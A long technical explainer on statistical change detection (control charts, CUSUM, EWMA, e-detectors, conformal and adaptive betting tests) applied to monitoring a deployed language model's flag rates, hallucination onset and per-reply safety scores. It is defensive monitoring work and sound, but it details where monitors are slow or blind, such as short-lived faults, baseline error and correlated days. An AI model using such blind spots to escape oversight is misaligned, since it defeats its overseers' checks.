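According to JMP's *Understanding Control Charts and Concepts of Variation*, Shewhart found that limits at three standard deviations balanced the detection of real changes against false alarms. His reason was economic, as Oregon State University Extension Service stresses, because chasing false alarms wastes time and money. Probability theory doesn't single out this multiple. For normally distributed data, three-sigma limits give a false alarm on 0.27% of days, or one every 370 days. According to SQC Online's *About Control Charts*, the British standard uses 3.09 sigma, which lowers the rate to 0.2%, or one every 500 days. A team has no reason to adopt either limit if its investigations cost more than a factory's or its missed changes do more harm.

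The figure of 370 days also depends on the counts being normally distributed, and counts of rare events aren't. A count can't fall below zero but can rise far above its average, so its upper tail is longer than its lower one. If flags were normally distributed, the upper limit in the example would produce a false alarm about every 740 days, but it actually produces one every 290 days.

Smaller counts make this worse. A textbook chapter, *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, describes a factory that tests wire bonds in batches of 16 and finds an average of 1.88 failures of one type per batch. The three-sigma limit is 5.99, so six failures raise an alarm, which happens on average once every 79 batches when the process hasn't changed. If the average were 2.0, the limit would be 6.24, an alarm would take seven failures, and false alarms would occur about once every 220 batches. This small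 difference in the average nearly triples the ARL0 because a count can only cross a limit in whole steps.

The lower limit has the opposite problem of signalling too rarely. In the example, only a day with no flags at all falls below it, which happens by chance about once in 60 years. A fall can matter as much as a rise, for instance if the judge has stopped detecting a type of violation. If the flag rate halved, the Shewhart chart would take about 150 days on average to signal, while a CUSUM designed to detect falls would take about three.

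Alternatively, the team can choose the limit from the distribution itself, which JMP's *Probability Limits on Control Charts* recommends for skewed data whose distribution is known. The team picks an acceptable ARL0 and looks up the count that comes closest to it. Alarms at 20, 21 and 22 flags give false alarms about every 290, 630 and 1,430 days. Because flags are whole numbers, a limit on a single day's count can't give an ARL0 between these values.

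### Run rules

Engineers noticed early on that Shewhart charts miss small, lasting changes. The Western Electric Company's remedy, published in 1956, was to add rules about patterns of points. In their usual form, the rules raise an alarm after any of the following:

- one point beyond three standard deviations
- two out of three successive points beyond two standard deviations on the same side
- four out of five successive points beyond one standard deviation on the same side
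- eight successive points on the same side of the centre line.

In the example, a day counts towards the second rule on the upper side if it has at least 17 flags, towards the third if it has at least 14, and towards the fourth if it has at least 11. Together the rules would detect the rise to 13 flags in roughly ten or eleven days, less than half the time the three-sigma limit needs alone.

Each rule also adds false alarms. On an unchanged day, the chance of more than 10 flags is 42% and the chance of fewer than 10 is 46%. Eight days in a row above the centre therefore occur about once every 1,900 days, and eight in a row below about once every 950. Adding the eight-in-a-row rule alone cuts the ARL0 from 290 days to about 200, and adding all three rules cuts it to about 130. The full set has a larger effect on independent, normally distributed data, where it cuts the ARL0 from 370 to about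 92.

Champ and Woodall's *Exact Results for Shewhart Control Charts with Supplementary Runs Rules* (1987) showed how to calculate such figures exactly, by treating the recent pattern of points as the state of a Markov chain, and compared the results with those of a CUSUM. The comparison matters because a team that adds rules to gain sensitivity can easily overlook the extra false alarms they bring. The rules are useful on the baseline, where a run or a cluster of high points can suggest what went wrong and when. For daily alarms, the EWMA and the CUSUM make better use of the same history.

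### The exponentially weighted moving average

An EWMA updates an average every day by moving it part of the way towards the new count:

zₜ = λxₜ + (1 − λ)zₜ₋₁

Here xₜ is today's count, zₜ₋₁ is yesterday's average, and the weight λ lies between 0 and 1. The average starts at the centre line, z₀ = 10. With λ = 0.15, today's count has a weight of 15%, yesterday's has just under 13%, and the count from ten days ago has about 3%.

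Averaging reduces the variance, so the limits are closer to the centre than those of a Shewhart chart. If σ is the standard deviation of a single day's count, they lie at

10 ± Lσ√(λ / (2 − λ))

where L plays the role of the three in three-sigma. These are the limits once the chart has been running for a while. In the first few days the average has had little chance to vary, and the exact formula, which Montana State University derives, multiplies the variance by 1 − (1 − λ)²ᵗ on day t.

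A small λ gives older data more weight and suits small changes, while λ = 1 turns the chart back into a Shewhart chart. Lucas and Saccucci (1990), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes*, calculated the best pairs of λ and L for normally distributed data. For an ARL0 of 300, the best λ is 0.05 to 0.06 for a shift of half a standard deviation, about 0.15 for one standard deviation and about 0.4 for two. They point out that the values customary at the time, 0.25 to 0.5, suit shifts of two standard deviations rather than one. A rise from 10 flags to 13 is a shift of 0.95 standard deviations, so the team should use λ = 0.15 and the matching L of 2.72. The limits are then 7.56 and 12.44, and the average delay, by the same calculations, is about ten days.

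An EWMA's weakness is inertia. If chance has carried the average close to its lower limit just before the rate rises, the average has further to climb to reach the upper limit. In the worst case that Lucas and Saccucci examined, this increased the delay in detecting a one-standard-deviation shift from about 10 observations to 13. But the EWMA is easy to explain to people outside the team, since at any time it is an estimate of the current level.

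### The CUSUM

The statistician E. S. Page introduced the CUSUM in *Continuous Inspection Schemes* (1954). It can be derived by asking, each day, how much better the new count fits the changed rate than the normal one. For Poisson counts with means of 10 and 13, the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities is

x ln(13/10) − 3

A count of 10 gives −0.38, which favours no change, and a count of 15 gives +0.94. Dividing by ln(13/10) leaves x − 11.43, so adding up the evidence is equivalent to adding up how far each count exceeds 11.43, the reference value k. The general formula, which the textbook chapter credits to Lucas, is k = (μ₁ − μ₀) / ln(μ₁/μ₀), where μ₀ is the normal mean and μ₁ is the mean the team wants to detect. Bourazas (2026) explains in *Statistical Process Control* that for normally distributed data, the best k is exactly halfway between the two means. Here that would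 be 11.5, which is close enough to 11.43 and easier to work with.

The CUSUM is then

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

and it raises an alarm when C reaches a threshold h. Flynn and Yoo (2019), in *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm*, set out why this works. Before a change the average step is negative, here −1.5 flags a day, so the sum keeps falling back to zero. After the change the average step is +1.5 and the sum climbs until it crosses the threshold, wherever that is. The restart at zero matters too. Without it, a quiet month would build up a large negative balance that a real rise would first have to pay off.

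The following example applies the charts to made-up counts from the first eight days after the rate rises to 13. The EWMA starts at 10, and the CUSUM starts at zero with k = 11.5.

| Day | Flags | EWMA (limit 12.44) | CUSUM (threshold 14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 10.30 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 15 | 11.01 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 9 | 10.70 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 11.50 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 13 | 11.72 | 7.5 |
| 6 | 11 | 11.62 | 7.0 |
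| 7 | 16 | 12.27 | 11.5 |
| 8 | 15 | 12.68 | 15.0 |

Both charts raise an alarm on day 8, although no day has had more than 16 flags and a Shewhart chart would still show no alarm. The two charts usually agree this closely. Lucas and Saccucci compared them over a wide range of settings and concluded that their run lengths differed so little in practice that a team could choose between them on other grounds.

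The CUSUM has the advantage of suggesting when the change began. The sum was last at zero just before day 1, so day 1 is the natural place to start looking for a cause. The average count since then is k plus the sum divided by the number of days, or 11.5 + 15/8 = 13.4. This average tends to overestimate the new level, because runs of unusually high days trigger many of the alarms.

A CUSUM of this form detects only rises. To catch falls, the team runs a second one that adds up k − x, with k below 10. Two CUSUMs with the same ARL0 produce about twice as many false alarms as one.

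### Choosing the threshold with Siegmund's approximation

For a Shewhart chart, the ARL0 is the reciprocal of one probability. For a CUSUM it depends on every path that the sum could take, and the exact equations have no convenient solution. David Siegmund's approximation, which Chen, Yang and Yao (2018), in *A new multivariate CUSUM chart using principal components*, write out, is accurate enough for a first design when the data are close to normal. Let Δ be the average daily step divided by the standard deviation of a day's count, and let b = h/σ + 1.166. Then

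average run length ≈ (e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²)

The 1.166 is needed because the sum moves in jumps and usually overshoots the threshold instead of landing on it.

To match the Shewhart chart, the team looks for the h that gives an ARL0 of 290 days. Taking σ as √10, or 3.16, it can check that h = 12.7 works:

- While the rate is normal, Δ = −1.5/3.16 = −0.474 and b = 12.7/3.16 + 1.166 = 5.18, so 2Δb = −4.92. The formula gives (136.5 − 4.92 − 1)/0.45, or 290 days.
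- After the rise to 13 flags, Δ = +0.474 and 2Δb = 4.92. The formula gives (0.007 + 4.92 − 1)/0.45, or 8.7 days.

The CUSUM therefore takes about 9 days where the Shewhart chart takes 23.

Siegmund's formula is only an approximation, and its ARL0 is less reliable for counts. A standard CUSUM has k half a standard deviation above the mean and h at five standard deviations. For normally distributed data, the formula gives this chart an ARL0 of 938 if it is one-sided and 469 if it is two-sided. The textbook chapter's more exact two-sided figure is 465. For counts with a mean of 4, a one-sided CUSUM with k = 5 and h = 10 is the same chart in units of standard deviations, but the chapter gives its ARL0 as only 422, because the long upper tail of the counts pushes the sum over the threshold more often. The formula is much more accurate for the delay in detecting a change. For a rise in the mean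 from 4 to 6, it gives about 10 observations, and the chapter gives 9.7.

The example has the same error, but it is smaller because the counts are larger. Using the Poisson distribution instead of the normal in the approximation gives an ARL0 nearer 210 days than 290 at h = 12.7. Raising the threshold to 14 brings the ARL0 back to about 280 days and adds about half a day to the delay, which is still about 9 days. A team that needs a firmer figure can simulate several thousand histories of an unchanged product and count the days until the first alarm in each, which takes a computer a few seconds.

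Flynn and Yoo show, without approximation, that the ARL0 is at least eʰ if the team leaves the evidence in logarithms instead of dividing by ln(13/10). A threshold of 14 flags is 3.67 on that scale, which guarantees an ARL0 of only 39 days. The actual ARL0 is about seven times that, so a team that relied on the guarantee would set its threshold much too high and detect changes late.

The 9-day figure is for a sum that is at zero when the rate rises. In routine use the sum will often be somewhat above zero, which shortens the delay. For the standard CUSUM and a shift of one standard deviation, Lucas and Saccucci give an average delay of 10.4 observations when the sum starts at zero and 9.6 in routine use.

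### Sudden large jumps

The CUSUM is better at detecting small changes, but not all changes. Flynn and Yoo describe the theorem that no other method with the same ARL0 has a shorter worst-case delay, but this holds only for the change the CUSUM was designed to detect. The table compares the example's Shewhart chart with a CUSUM with k = 11.5 and h = 14. The CUSUM figures are approximate.

| True rate | Flags a day | Shewhart chart, average days to alarm | CUSUM, average days to alarm |
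|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50% (unchanged) | 10 | 290 | 280 |
| 0.55% | 11 | 107 | 50 |
| 0.65% | 13 | 23 | 9 |
| 0.80% | 16 | 5.3 | 3.8 |
| 1.00% | 20 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| 1.25% | 25 | 1.2 | 1.6 |

Once the rate has doubled, the Shewhart chart is slightly faster. It raises an alarm at 20 flags in a day, whereas a CUSUM that starts from zero needs 26 to raise one on the first day. The difference is only hours, and it disappears for very large jumps because both charts respond immediately. The delay could still matter if a faulty update were causing harm at scale.

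Many teams will want to use both kinds of chart. Lucas and Saccucci suggest adding Shewhart limits at 4 to 4.5 standard deviations to an EWMA, which is far enough out to cause few false alarms. The same idea works with a CUSUM. In the example, a limit of four standard deviations is 23 flags, which an unchanged product reaches about once in nine years. Adding that limit gives a much better trade-off between false alarms and delay than the run rules do. It lowers the ARL0 from about 280 days to about 260 and cuts the delay in detecting a jump to 25 flags from 1.6 days to 1.3.

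### Restarting after an alarm

If the team finds a fault and repairs it, the old baseline still applies and the team restarts the CUSUM. Because the repair may not have worked, the textbook chapter recommends a head start, which means restarting the sum at half the threshold (7 in the example) instead of at zero. The sum then has only half as far to climb if the repair has failed, and it soon drifts down to zero if the repair has worked. For the standard CUSUM, a head start cuts the average delay in detecting a one-standard-deviation shift from 10.4 observations to 6.4 and lowers the ARL0 only from 465 to 430. Narrower limits in the first days can similarly speed up detection with an EWMA.

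If the team finds a cause, it should also remove the affected days from any data it uses to estimate the baseline. If it finds none, it should keep them. Maghsoodloo gives this as the standard rule in manufacturing. Routine variation includes high days, so a team that deletes each one it cannot explain will underestimate the standard deviation, set its limits too close together and get more false alarms, which may lead it to delete still more days.

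If the change is permanent, as when the team has decided to accept a new model version, the chart needs a new centre line. The team cannot estimate it reliably from the days that led to the alarm. In the example there are only eight such days, so their average of 13.4 flags has a standard error of about 1.3, and it is probably too high. The team has to collect fresh data, and until it has several weeks' worth, it can use provisional limits and rely more on fixed probes. If the new level turns out to be 13 flags a day, the Shewhart limit moves to 24 flags and the CUSUM needs a new k and h.

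### When the assumptions fail

All these run lengths assume a known baseline, independent observations and a stable measurement. Live products seldom satisfy any of the three exactly.

A baseline estimated from 40 days has a standard error of half a flag. If the true normal level is 10.5 flags a day and the team believes it is 10, the Shewhart chart's ARL0 falls from 290 days to about 170. The CUSUM's falls from 280 to about 110, because it adds up the extra half a flag every day and so reacts to a small error in the baseline as it would to a small change in the model. One precaution is to widen the limits. The textbook chapter demonstrates a method by Gandy and Kvaløy that repeatedly resamples the baseline to find limits that achieve the intended ARL0 with 90% probability. With 100 baseline observations, this raised an EWMA's L from 2.94 to 3.38.

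Dependence between days also affects some charts more than others. SAS's *EWMACHART Statement* notes that the published run-length tables for EWMAs assume independent data, usually normal. If high days tend to follow high days, a Shewhart chart with the right standard deviation still raises about as many false alarms overall, though they come in clusters. A CUSUM adds successive days together, so a run of high days triggers it as a lasting change would. With a correlation of 0.3 between neighbouring days, the example's ARL0 would fall from 280 days to roughly 50. Xie argues that for language models the change to look for is often in how each score depends on the past, not in the overall average. Charting forecast errors is one way to look for it.

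Overdispersion makes all three charts slower to detect a change, because the team must set them using the larger standard deviation it observes. When this product's true rate varies between days, the standard deviation is 5.1 flags, and a CUSUM with an ARL0 of 290 days takes about 18 days to detect the rise to 13 flags.

A control chart can also raise an alarm because the measurement has changed, even if the model's behaviour has not. A judge update that wrongly flags an extra 0.15% of conversations produces the same rise from 10 flags to 13 as a real change in the model, and no setting of k, h, λ or L can separate the two. The regular check of the judge against human-labelled conversations therefore needs its own control chart.

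## Sequential tests when normal behaviour is only partly known

A control chart's calculated run lengths are accurate only if the team knows how the charted measure varies on a normal day. A team can estimate that for a daily count of flags, but nobody can write down the probability of every reply a model might normally give. An older body of theory gives the shortest possible delay in detecting a change when the team knows everything about the data, and a newer one limits false alarms when the team knows very little.

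### Why a daily significance test misleads

Suppose a team sends a model the same probes every day and tests each evening, at the 5% level, whether the average of all the results so far differs from a known baseline. The team will act on the first significant result, so each test adds another chance of a false positive. If the model hasn't changed and the results are normally distributed, the chance of at least one false positive is 14% after five evenings, 25% after 20 and 32% after 50. If each test used only that day's data, the chance after 20 evenings would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Pooling the data slows this increase because successive tests share most of their data, but a team that continues for long enough will eventually get a false positive. Pooling also dilutes real changes, because if the model changes on day 101, the average still includes 100 days of normal results.

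The same thing happens within a single reply. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) studies monitors that check a reply after every token, with replies averaging about 120 tokens. If such a monitor has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm at each token, it will interrupt about 70% of faultless replies of that length. To interrupt only 1% of them, it needs a false-alarm rate of about 0.01% per token. Xie points out that repeatedly prompting a model and using only some of its answers also undermines ordinary statistical guarantees.

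A team that plans 20 tests can divide the 5% chance of a false alarm among them. Monitoring has no planned end, so the team would have to give each new day a smaller share, and the test would be much stricter in the third year than in the first week. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, note that when a rule limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, its delay in detecting a change typically grows with the logarithm of the time before the change. Setting a minimum for the average time between false alarms, the ARL0, avoids this.

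### The change-point problem

Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024) formalise the problem in *Beyond boundaries*. Observations X₁, X₂, … arrive one at a time, following one distribution, f₀, up to an unknown time ν and another, f₁, afterwards. An alarm rule sets off an alarm at a time T, using only the data seen so far. The team requires T to average at least γ if no change occurs, which sets a lower bound on the ARL0. Among the rules that meet this requirement, the team wants the one with the shortest delay, T − ν.

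No single rule has the shortest average delay for every possible ν, because a rule that is more sensitive in the first week must be less sensitive later. In 1971, the statistician Gary Lorden proposed judging each rule by its worst case, which is its average delay when the change time and the data before it are those that make the delay longest. For a CUSUM, the worst data are those that leave the sum at zero just before the change. Moshe Pollak later suggested a milder criterion, which *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) describes. It also uses the worst change time but averages over the data before the change.

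As in the CUSUM, the evidence from each observation is its log-likelihood ratio, log(f₁(x) / f₀(x)). After the change, this ratio averages D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If a product's daily flags rise from 10 to 13, D is 13 ln(13/10) − 3, or 0.41 a day.

Lorden's proof imagines a separate test starting at every possible change time. Each test adds up the log-likelihood ratios from its own start and stops if the total reaches log γ. While nothing has changed, any one test has at most a 1/γ chance of ever stopping. Lorden showed that the first of them to stop then takes at least γ observations on average. After a change, evidence arrives at a rate of D per observation, so

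delay ≈ log γ / D

The CUSUM combines all these tests into a single running sum, which equals the largest of their totals, or zero if all are negative. Lorden proved that no rule can shorten this delay by a meaningful proportion when γ is large. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that the CUSUM is exactly optimal under Lorden's criterion for every γ, provided the observations are independent and the team knows both distributions.

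Tze Leung Lai extended the theory to dependent data in 1998. As *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025) recounts, the CUSUM still attains the shortest possible delay for large γ under certain conditions. Its log-likelihood ratios must then account for how each observation depends on earlier ones, so the team needs to know even more about normal behaviour.

### The Shiryaev–Roberts alternative

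The CUSUM keeps only the most convincing start time. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure adds up the likelihood ratios for all of them:

Rₙ = (1 + Rₙ₋₁) × f₁(xₙ) / f₀(xₙ)

*State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2011) traces the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure to independent work by Albert Shiryaev and S. W. Roberts in the 1960s. It is the best rule for a change that comes after a long time, when the monitor may already have been reset after many false alarms. In a numerical comparison that Bartroff and Tartakovsky summarise, the CUSUM detected the change faster when it came soon after monitoring began, and Shiryaev–Roberts was faster when it came late. *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009) stresses that the two need quite different thresholds for the same false-alarm rate, so a team can't reuse one procedure's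 threshold for the other.

### What the theory implies in practice

The delay grows only with the logarithm of the ARL0, so making false alarms rarer adds little delay. Smaller changes take much longer to detect. For normally distributed data, D is half the square of the shift measured in standard deviations, so halving the shift cuts the evidence per observation to a quarter and roughly quadruples the delay when the ARL0 is very long.

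The table applies Siegmund's approximation to the product with 10 flags a day. Each row uses a CUSUM designed for that particular change.

| Change in daily flags | Delay at an ARL0 of 290 days | At 580 days | At 2,900 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 13 | 9 days | 10 days | 14 days |
| 10 to 11.5 | 24 days | 29 days | 43 days |

Doubling the ARL0 adds 1.5 to 6 days to the delay. Halving the change multiplies the delay by 2.7 at an ARL0 of 290 days and by just over three at 2,900. The factor stays below four because a CUSUM designed for a smaller change moves more slowly and has fewer chances to raise a false alarm, so it can signal on less evidence. The simple formula also overestimates the first delay in the table, giving 14 days instead of 9, so it is better for comparing designs than for predicting delays.

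By the same formula, a more informative measure shortens the delay. If sampling is the only source of noise, scoring twice as many conversations doubles D and halves the delay. To halve the delay by accepting more false alarms, the team would have to reduce γ to its square root.

### When the team doesn't know the distributions

A team rarely knows f₁ in advance. Lorden's 1971 paper also gave a rule for this case, which tries every possible size of change and uses the one that fits best. For large γ, its delay matches that of a CUSUM designed for the true change. But the rule re-examines all the past data at each step, so the computation keeps growing. Lorden and Pollak later proposed a method that needs less computation. It estimates the change from earlier observations only and applies the estimate to the next one. Betting methods use the same principle.

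A missing f₀ is a harder problem, because the false-alarm rate depends on it. Flynn and Yoo replace the formula for f₀ with a store of normal examples. Their kernel CUSUM takes new observations two at a time and compares them with two stored examples. It adds the similarity between the two new observations to the similarity between the two stored ones, then subtracts the similarities between new and stored. The result averages zero before a change and more than zero afterwards. The method also subtracts a small constant at each step, so that the running sum drifts down while behaviour is normal.

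In one simulated series, the variance quadrupled at observation 200. An ordinary CUSUM, given the distributions before and after the change, raised an alarm at observation 212, and the kernel version raised one at 225. This is a single run, and the thresholds were not set to give the two methods the same false alarm rate, so it only illustrates the method.

### Testing by betting

Betting can limit false alarms without a formula for f₀. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and, before each observation, bets that the model has changed. The bets must be fair or unfavourable to the gambler as long as nothing has changed, so no betting strategy has a positive expected profit in that case. A large profit is therefore evidence that the model has changed.

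Replies to the earlier probe are longer than the baseline median half the time. The gambler bets on long replies, multiplying their wealth by 1.5 after a long reply and by 0.5 after a short one. The average multiplier is 1 while the model is unchanged, so the bet is fair. Ville's inequality then implies that a gambler who starts with one unit has at most an α chance of ever reaching 1/α units. For example, the chance of ever reaching 100 units is at most 1%, however often the team looks.

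If an update makes 75% of replies long, the logarithm of the wealth grows by 0.13 per reply on average. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two kinds of reply, because the multipliers are the likelihood ratios, 0.75/0.5 and 0.25/0.5. But before the update, the wealth typically shrinks by 13% with every reply, so after 100 replies it is less than a millionth of a unit. The gambler would then need about 110 replies from the changed model to get back to one unit.

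### The e-detector

The e-detector, which Shin and colleagues introduced, solves this by giving the gambler a new unit before every observation. The total wealth M follows

Mₜ = (1 + Mₜ₋₁) × (multiplier at time t), starting from M₀ = 0

This has the same form as the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, with the bet's multiplier in place of the likelihood ratio. The team raises an alarm when M reaches 1/α. Here is a made-up run with a threshold of 20:

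| Hour | Reply | Wealth with the new unit | Multiplier | Wealth after the bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 2 | Long | 1.50 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 3 | Long | 3.25 | 1.5 | 4.88 |
| 4 | Short | 5.88 | 0.5 | 2.94 |
| 5 | Long | 3.94 | 1.5 | 5.91 |
| 6 | Long | 6.91 | 1.5 | 10.36 |
| 7 | Long | 11.36 | 1.5 | 17.04 |
| 8 | Long | 18.04 | 1.5 | 27.06 |

The ARL0 is at least 1/α. By time t the gambler has received t units, and fair bets can't increase them on average, so the expected wealth is at most t. No rule for when to stop can make fair bets profitable on average, so the average wealth at the alarm is likewise at most the average time of the alarm. That wealth is at least 1/α by definition, so the average time is too.

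In this example, the threshold of 20 guarantees an ARL0 of at least 20 hours. The true ARL0 can't be much higher, because the bet is exactly fair and the wealth at the alarm can't exceed 31.5. With a threshold of 2,046, the ARL0 is at least as long as that of the rule that waits for ten long replies in a row. The e-detector would then take roughly 40 hours to detect the change to 75% long replies, compared with 67 for the ten-in-a-row rule.

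Shin and colleagues also define a CUSUM version, which uses the largest single stake instead of the total. At the same threshold, it never raises an alarm before the Shiryaev–Roberts version does, so they recommend Shiryaev–Roberts when the team can't simulate normal behaviour to find a lower threshold.

### What a fair bet requires

The team can set up a fair bet without knowing the whole distribution of scores. Suppose a score always lies between 0 and 1, and its expected value in normal times, given everything seen so far, never exceeds m. Then a multiplier of 1 + λ(x − m) is fair or worse for the gambler, where x is the new score and λ is a bet size small enough to keep the multiplier positive. This holds even if the scores are correlated and their variance changes from day to day.

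Shin and colleagues demonstrate this with eight seasons of Cleveland Cavaliers basketball results. They defined normal play as an expected points difference of −1 or worse and assumed only that no game would be decided by more than 80 points. With an ARL0 of at least 1,000 games, the detector raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James rejoined the team.

This robustness means the test can miss real changes. If a product's expected flag rate varies between 0.3% and 0.7% in normal times, the team has to bet against the hypothesis that the rate is at most 0.7%. The test will not detect a lasting rise from 0.5% to 0.65%, because 0.65% is within the normal range.

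The size of the bet also matters. If the share of long replies rises only to 60%, the bet designed for 75% is too large. Each bet still gains money on average, but the losses after short replies compound, so a stake typically shrinks over many replies. With multipliers of 1.2 and 0.8, it would typically grow slowly. A team that doesn't know what change to expect can split each new unit among several bets, because an average of e-detectors is itself an e-detector. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) describes such mixtures as the way to handle an unknown f₁. With ten bets, the best one has to reach at most ten times the usual threshold, which adds at most ln(10) / D to the delay.

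### Conformal test martingales

A conformal test martingale is a betting test based on ranks. The team chooses a score for how strange an observation looks, such as its distance from the average of some normal examples, and ranks each new observation among the earlier ones by that score. If the order of the data carries no information, a property called exchangeability, every rank is equally likely whatever the underlying distribution. The team bets that strange observations will become more common.

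Let p be the share of observations at least as strange as the new one. A multiplier of 2 − 2p is fair because p averages one half when behaviour is normal. A p of 0.03 multiplies the wealth by 1.94, and a p of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.2.

An e-detector can use the resulting wealth, as Shin and colleagues explain, and the threshold of 1/α still guarantees the ARL0. The team needs no model of normal text, but the data must be exchangeable, and a weekly cycle is enough to violate that condition. Xie doubts that deployed language models satisfy it, because each interaction can depend on earlier ones. Another weakness is that new behaviour stops looking unusual once the comparison set contains enough of it.

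### Adaptive bets on unstructured text

Conformal methods usually fix the strangeness score in advance, so a poor choice can make them very slow. Zhou and colleagues let the gambler learn what to bet on. At each step their method estimates when a change might have happened and trains a classifier to separate the observations before that point from those after it. The classifier then scores the next observation, which it has not yet seen. The multiplier is

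1 + 0.5 × (score of the new observation − average score of the calibration set)

where the calibration set is a sample of normal observations that the classifier never uses for training. If the new observation scores 0.9 and the calibration set averages 0.4, the wealth grows by 25%. If it scores 0.2, the wealth falls by 10%.

The calibration average is only an estimate of the true normal average, so the bet is only approximately fair. The paper proves that the ARL0 guarantee holds in the limit of a large calibration set, and it uses simulations to check smaller sets. Of the sizes tried, from 10 to 1,000, only 10 missed the target ARL0, and only when that target was the longest, 10,000. The paper's experiments therefore use 30 examples. The simulations drew a new calibration set for each of 2,000 series, but a real team has only one set. If its 30 examples are unusual, the team could get false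 alarms more often than the simulated average suggests.

The authors tested several kinds of adaptive bet. One used embeddings. Another had a language model propose yes-or-no questions, such as whether a restaurant review mentions the atmosphere, and a third averaged these two detectors. For comparison, they ran conformal monitors with fixed scores at the same nominal ARL0, on three sources of data:

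- In restaurant reviews, the share that mentioned the atmosphere rose from 52% to 88%. The language-model questions detected this fastest and were only slightly slower than a monitor given the true direction of the change.
- In bird photographs, the share showing a yellow bill rose from 17% to 64%, or in a separate test the share showing a white crown rose from 30% to 95%. The combined detector was fastest in both.
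- The third source was a clinical AI scribe, which drafts doctors' notes, at the University of California, San Francisco. The supplier had updated its model in February 2026, and the monitors watched how rheumatologists edited the drafts. The combined and embedding detectors were fastest.

All the adaptive monitors clearly beat the fixed ones on the reviews, the white crowns and the scribe. On the yellow bills, one fixed monitor set up to look for the right change did about as well as the slower adaptive ones. The paper plots average delays across a range of ARL0 values rather than giving single figures. It counts a series with no alarm as if the alarm came at the end of the series, which is 300 observations after the change for reviews and photographs and 150 for notes. This understates the delay of any monitor that often misses the change, so the slowest monitors probably did worse than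 the curves suggest.

A fixed monitor built from a written description of the right change was surprisingly slow on the reviews, so a team may know what it fears and still fail to turn that into a good direction in embedding space. The language-model questions also help explain the alarm. With the scribe, the answers indicated that doctors were deleting unneeded material less often after the update, which matched what the rheumatologists had reported. In one series, the share of notes with such deletions fell from 91% to 68%. Using the questions cost a median of about $14 per series of notes.

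The largest difference between these experiments and live monitoring is that the experiments used independent observations, as the theory assumes. The researchers sampled each series from a pool of normal data and then from a pool of changed data, which removed any resemblance between neighbouring days. The results therefore show that the method can learn an unfamiliar change quickly, but they don't show that its false-alarm rate would hold through weekly cycles or a week of unusual news. The language model that answers the questions must also stay the same, as must any model used as a judge.

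### Detecting the start of a hallucination

Sequential tests can also run inside a single reply to detect when a model starts to make things up. Itkin tested this on 2,700 replies, 943 of which contained at least one passage that human annotators had marked as hallucinated. Itkin gave each detector 33 features of every token, including its logprob, and set its ARL0 to 100 tokens.

| Detector | Average delay for the onsets it caught (tokens) | Share of onsets caught |
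|---|---|---|
| Linear score for each token | 30.8 | 31% |
| Non-linear score for each token | 17.9 | 40% |
| Recurrent network | 13.4 | 30% |
| Recurrent network with a CUSUM | 11.5 | 24% |

A recurrent network carries information forward from earlier tokens, so Itkin treats it as a CUSUM with a learned measure of evidence. The network reacts in 11 to 13 tokens, compared with 31 for the linear score. Most of that gain came from replacing the linear score with a non-linear one, which saved 12.9 tokens. Adding a CUSUM to the non-linear score saved another 4.5, and the recurrent network's further advantage of 1.9 tokens was within the noise.

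The CUSUM did worse than no CUSUM when Itkin wrongly assumed that the features were normally distributed and independent of one another. Its delay was about 41 tokens. The theoretical optimum for these features is about 1.3 tokens, or ln(100) / 3.5, where 3.5 is the estimated divergence per token. The learned score captures only 0.78 of the 3.5, which accounts for much of the gap from the optimum.

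These delays also exclude the onsets that the detectors missed. When Itkin counted each miss as a delay lasting to the end of the reply, the average delay rose to between 56 and 66 tokens. The false-alarm rate is too high for most products, because an ARL0 of 100 tokens would produce roughly one false alarm per faultless reply of about 120 tokens.

In theory, a much longer ARL0 should be feasible if the change lasts until the detector finds it. Allowing one false alarm per 100 replies means an ARL0 of 12,000 tokens, which only doubles log γ. But the average hallucinated passage lasts only about 11 tokens, so a detector that needs 20 tokens of evidence will miss most such passages. The same limit applies to any short-lived fault, such as a misconfigured server that engineers replace within the hour.

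### A single calibrated threshold

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, tested whether sequential methods are needed at all within a reply or conversation. Their monitor scores the output for safety at every step and raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a fixed threshold. To set the threshold, they run the monitor on labelled examples from start to finish and count how many safe ones it would interrupt at any point, which accounts for the repeated checks. With 199 safe examples and a false-alarm target of 5%, the basic version allows at most nine interruptions, since (9 + 1) / 200 is 5%. A stricter version adds a margin for the chance that the examples are unrepresentative.

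They compared this with e-valuator, which estimates how much more likely the scores so far would be in a failed output than in a successful one, and treats that ratio as a gambler's wealth. The tests covered step-by-step mathematics solutions by Claude Haiku 4.5 and the small model Mistral 7B, and two collections of harmful exchanges.

The simple thresholds flagged wrong solutions after about half the steps, much earlier than e-valuator. One version of e-valuator caught the largest share of failures in the multi-turn attacks, while the simple thresholds caught the largest share in the single-turn exchanges. The version of e-valuator with the strongest theoretical guarantee exceeded its false-alarm limit on Mistral's solutions when that limit was 5% or 10%. The guarantee requires the true likelihood ratio, but the method has only an estimate of it.

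The quality of the score again made a large difference. At a false-alarm target of 30%, monitors that used a specialised model to check each step caught over 90% of Mistral's wrong solutions, while those that used Mistral's own logprobs caught about half.

### When elaborate methods pay

These two studies suggest that a team should improve its score before refining its alarm rule. Within a reply, the sequence is short and the team can collect hundreds of complete, labelled examples, so it can measure a simple threshold's false-alarm rate directly. A sequential test then adds little and requires the team to estimate more quantities.

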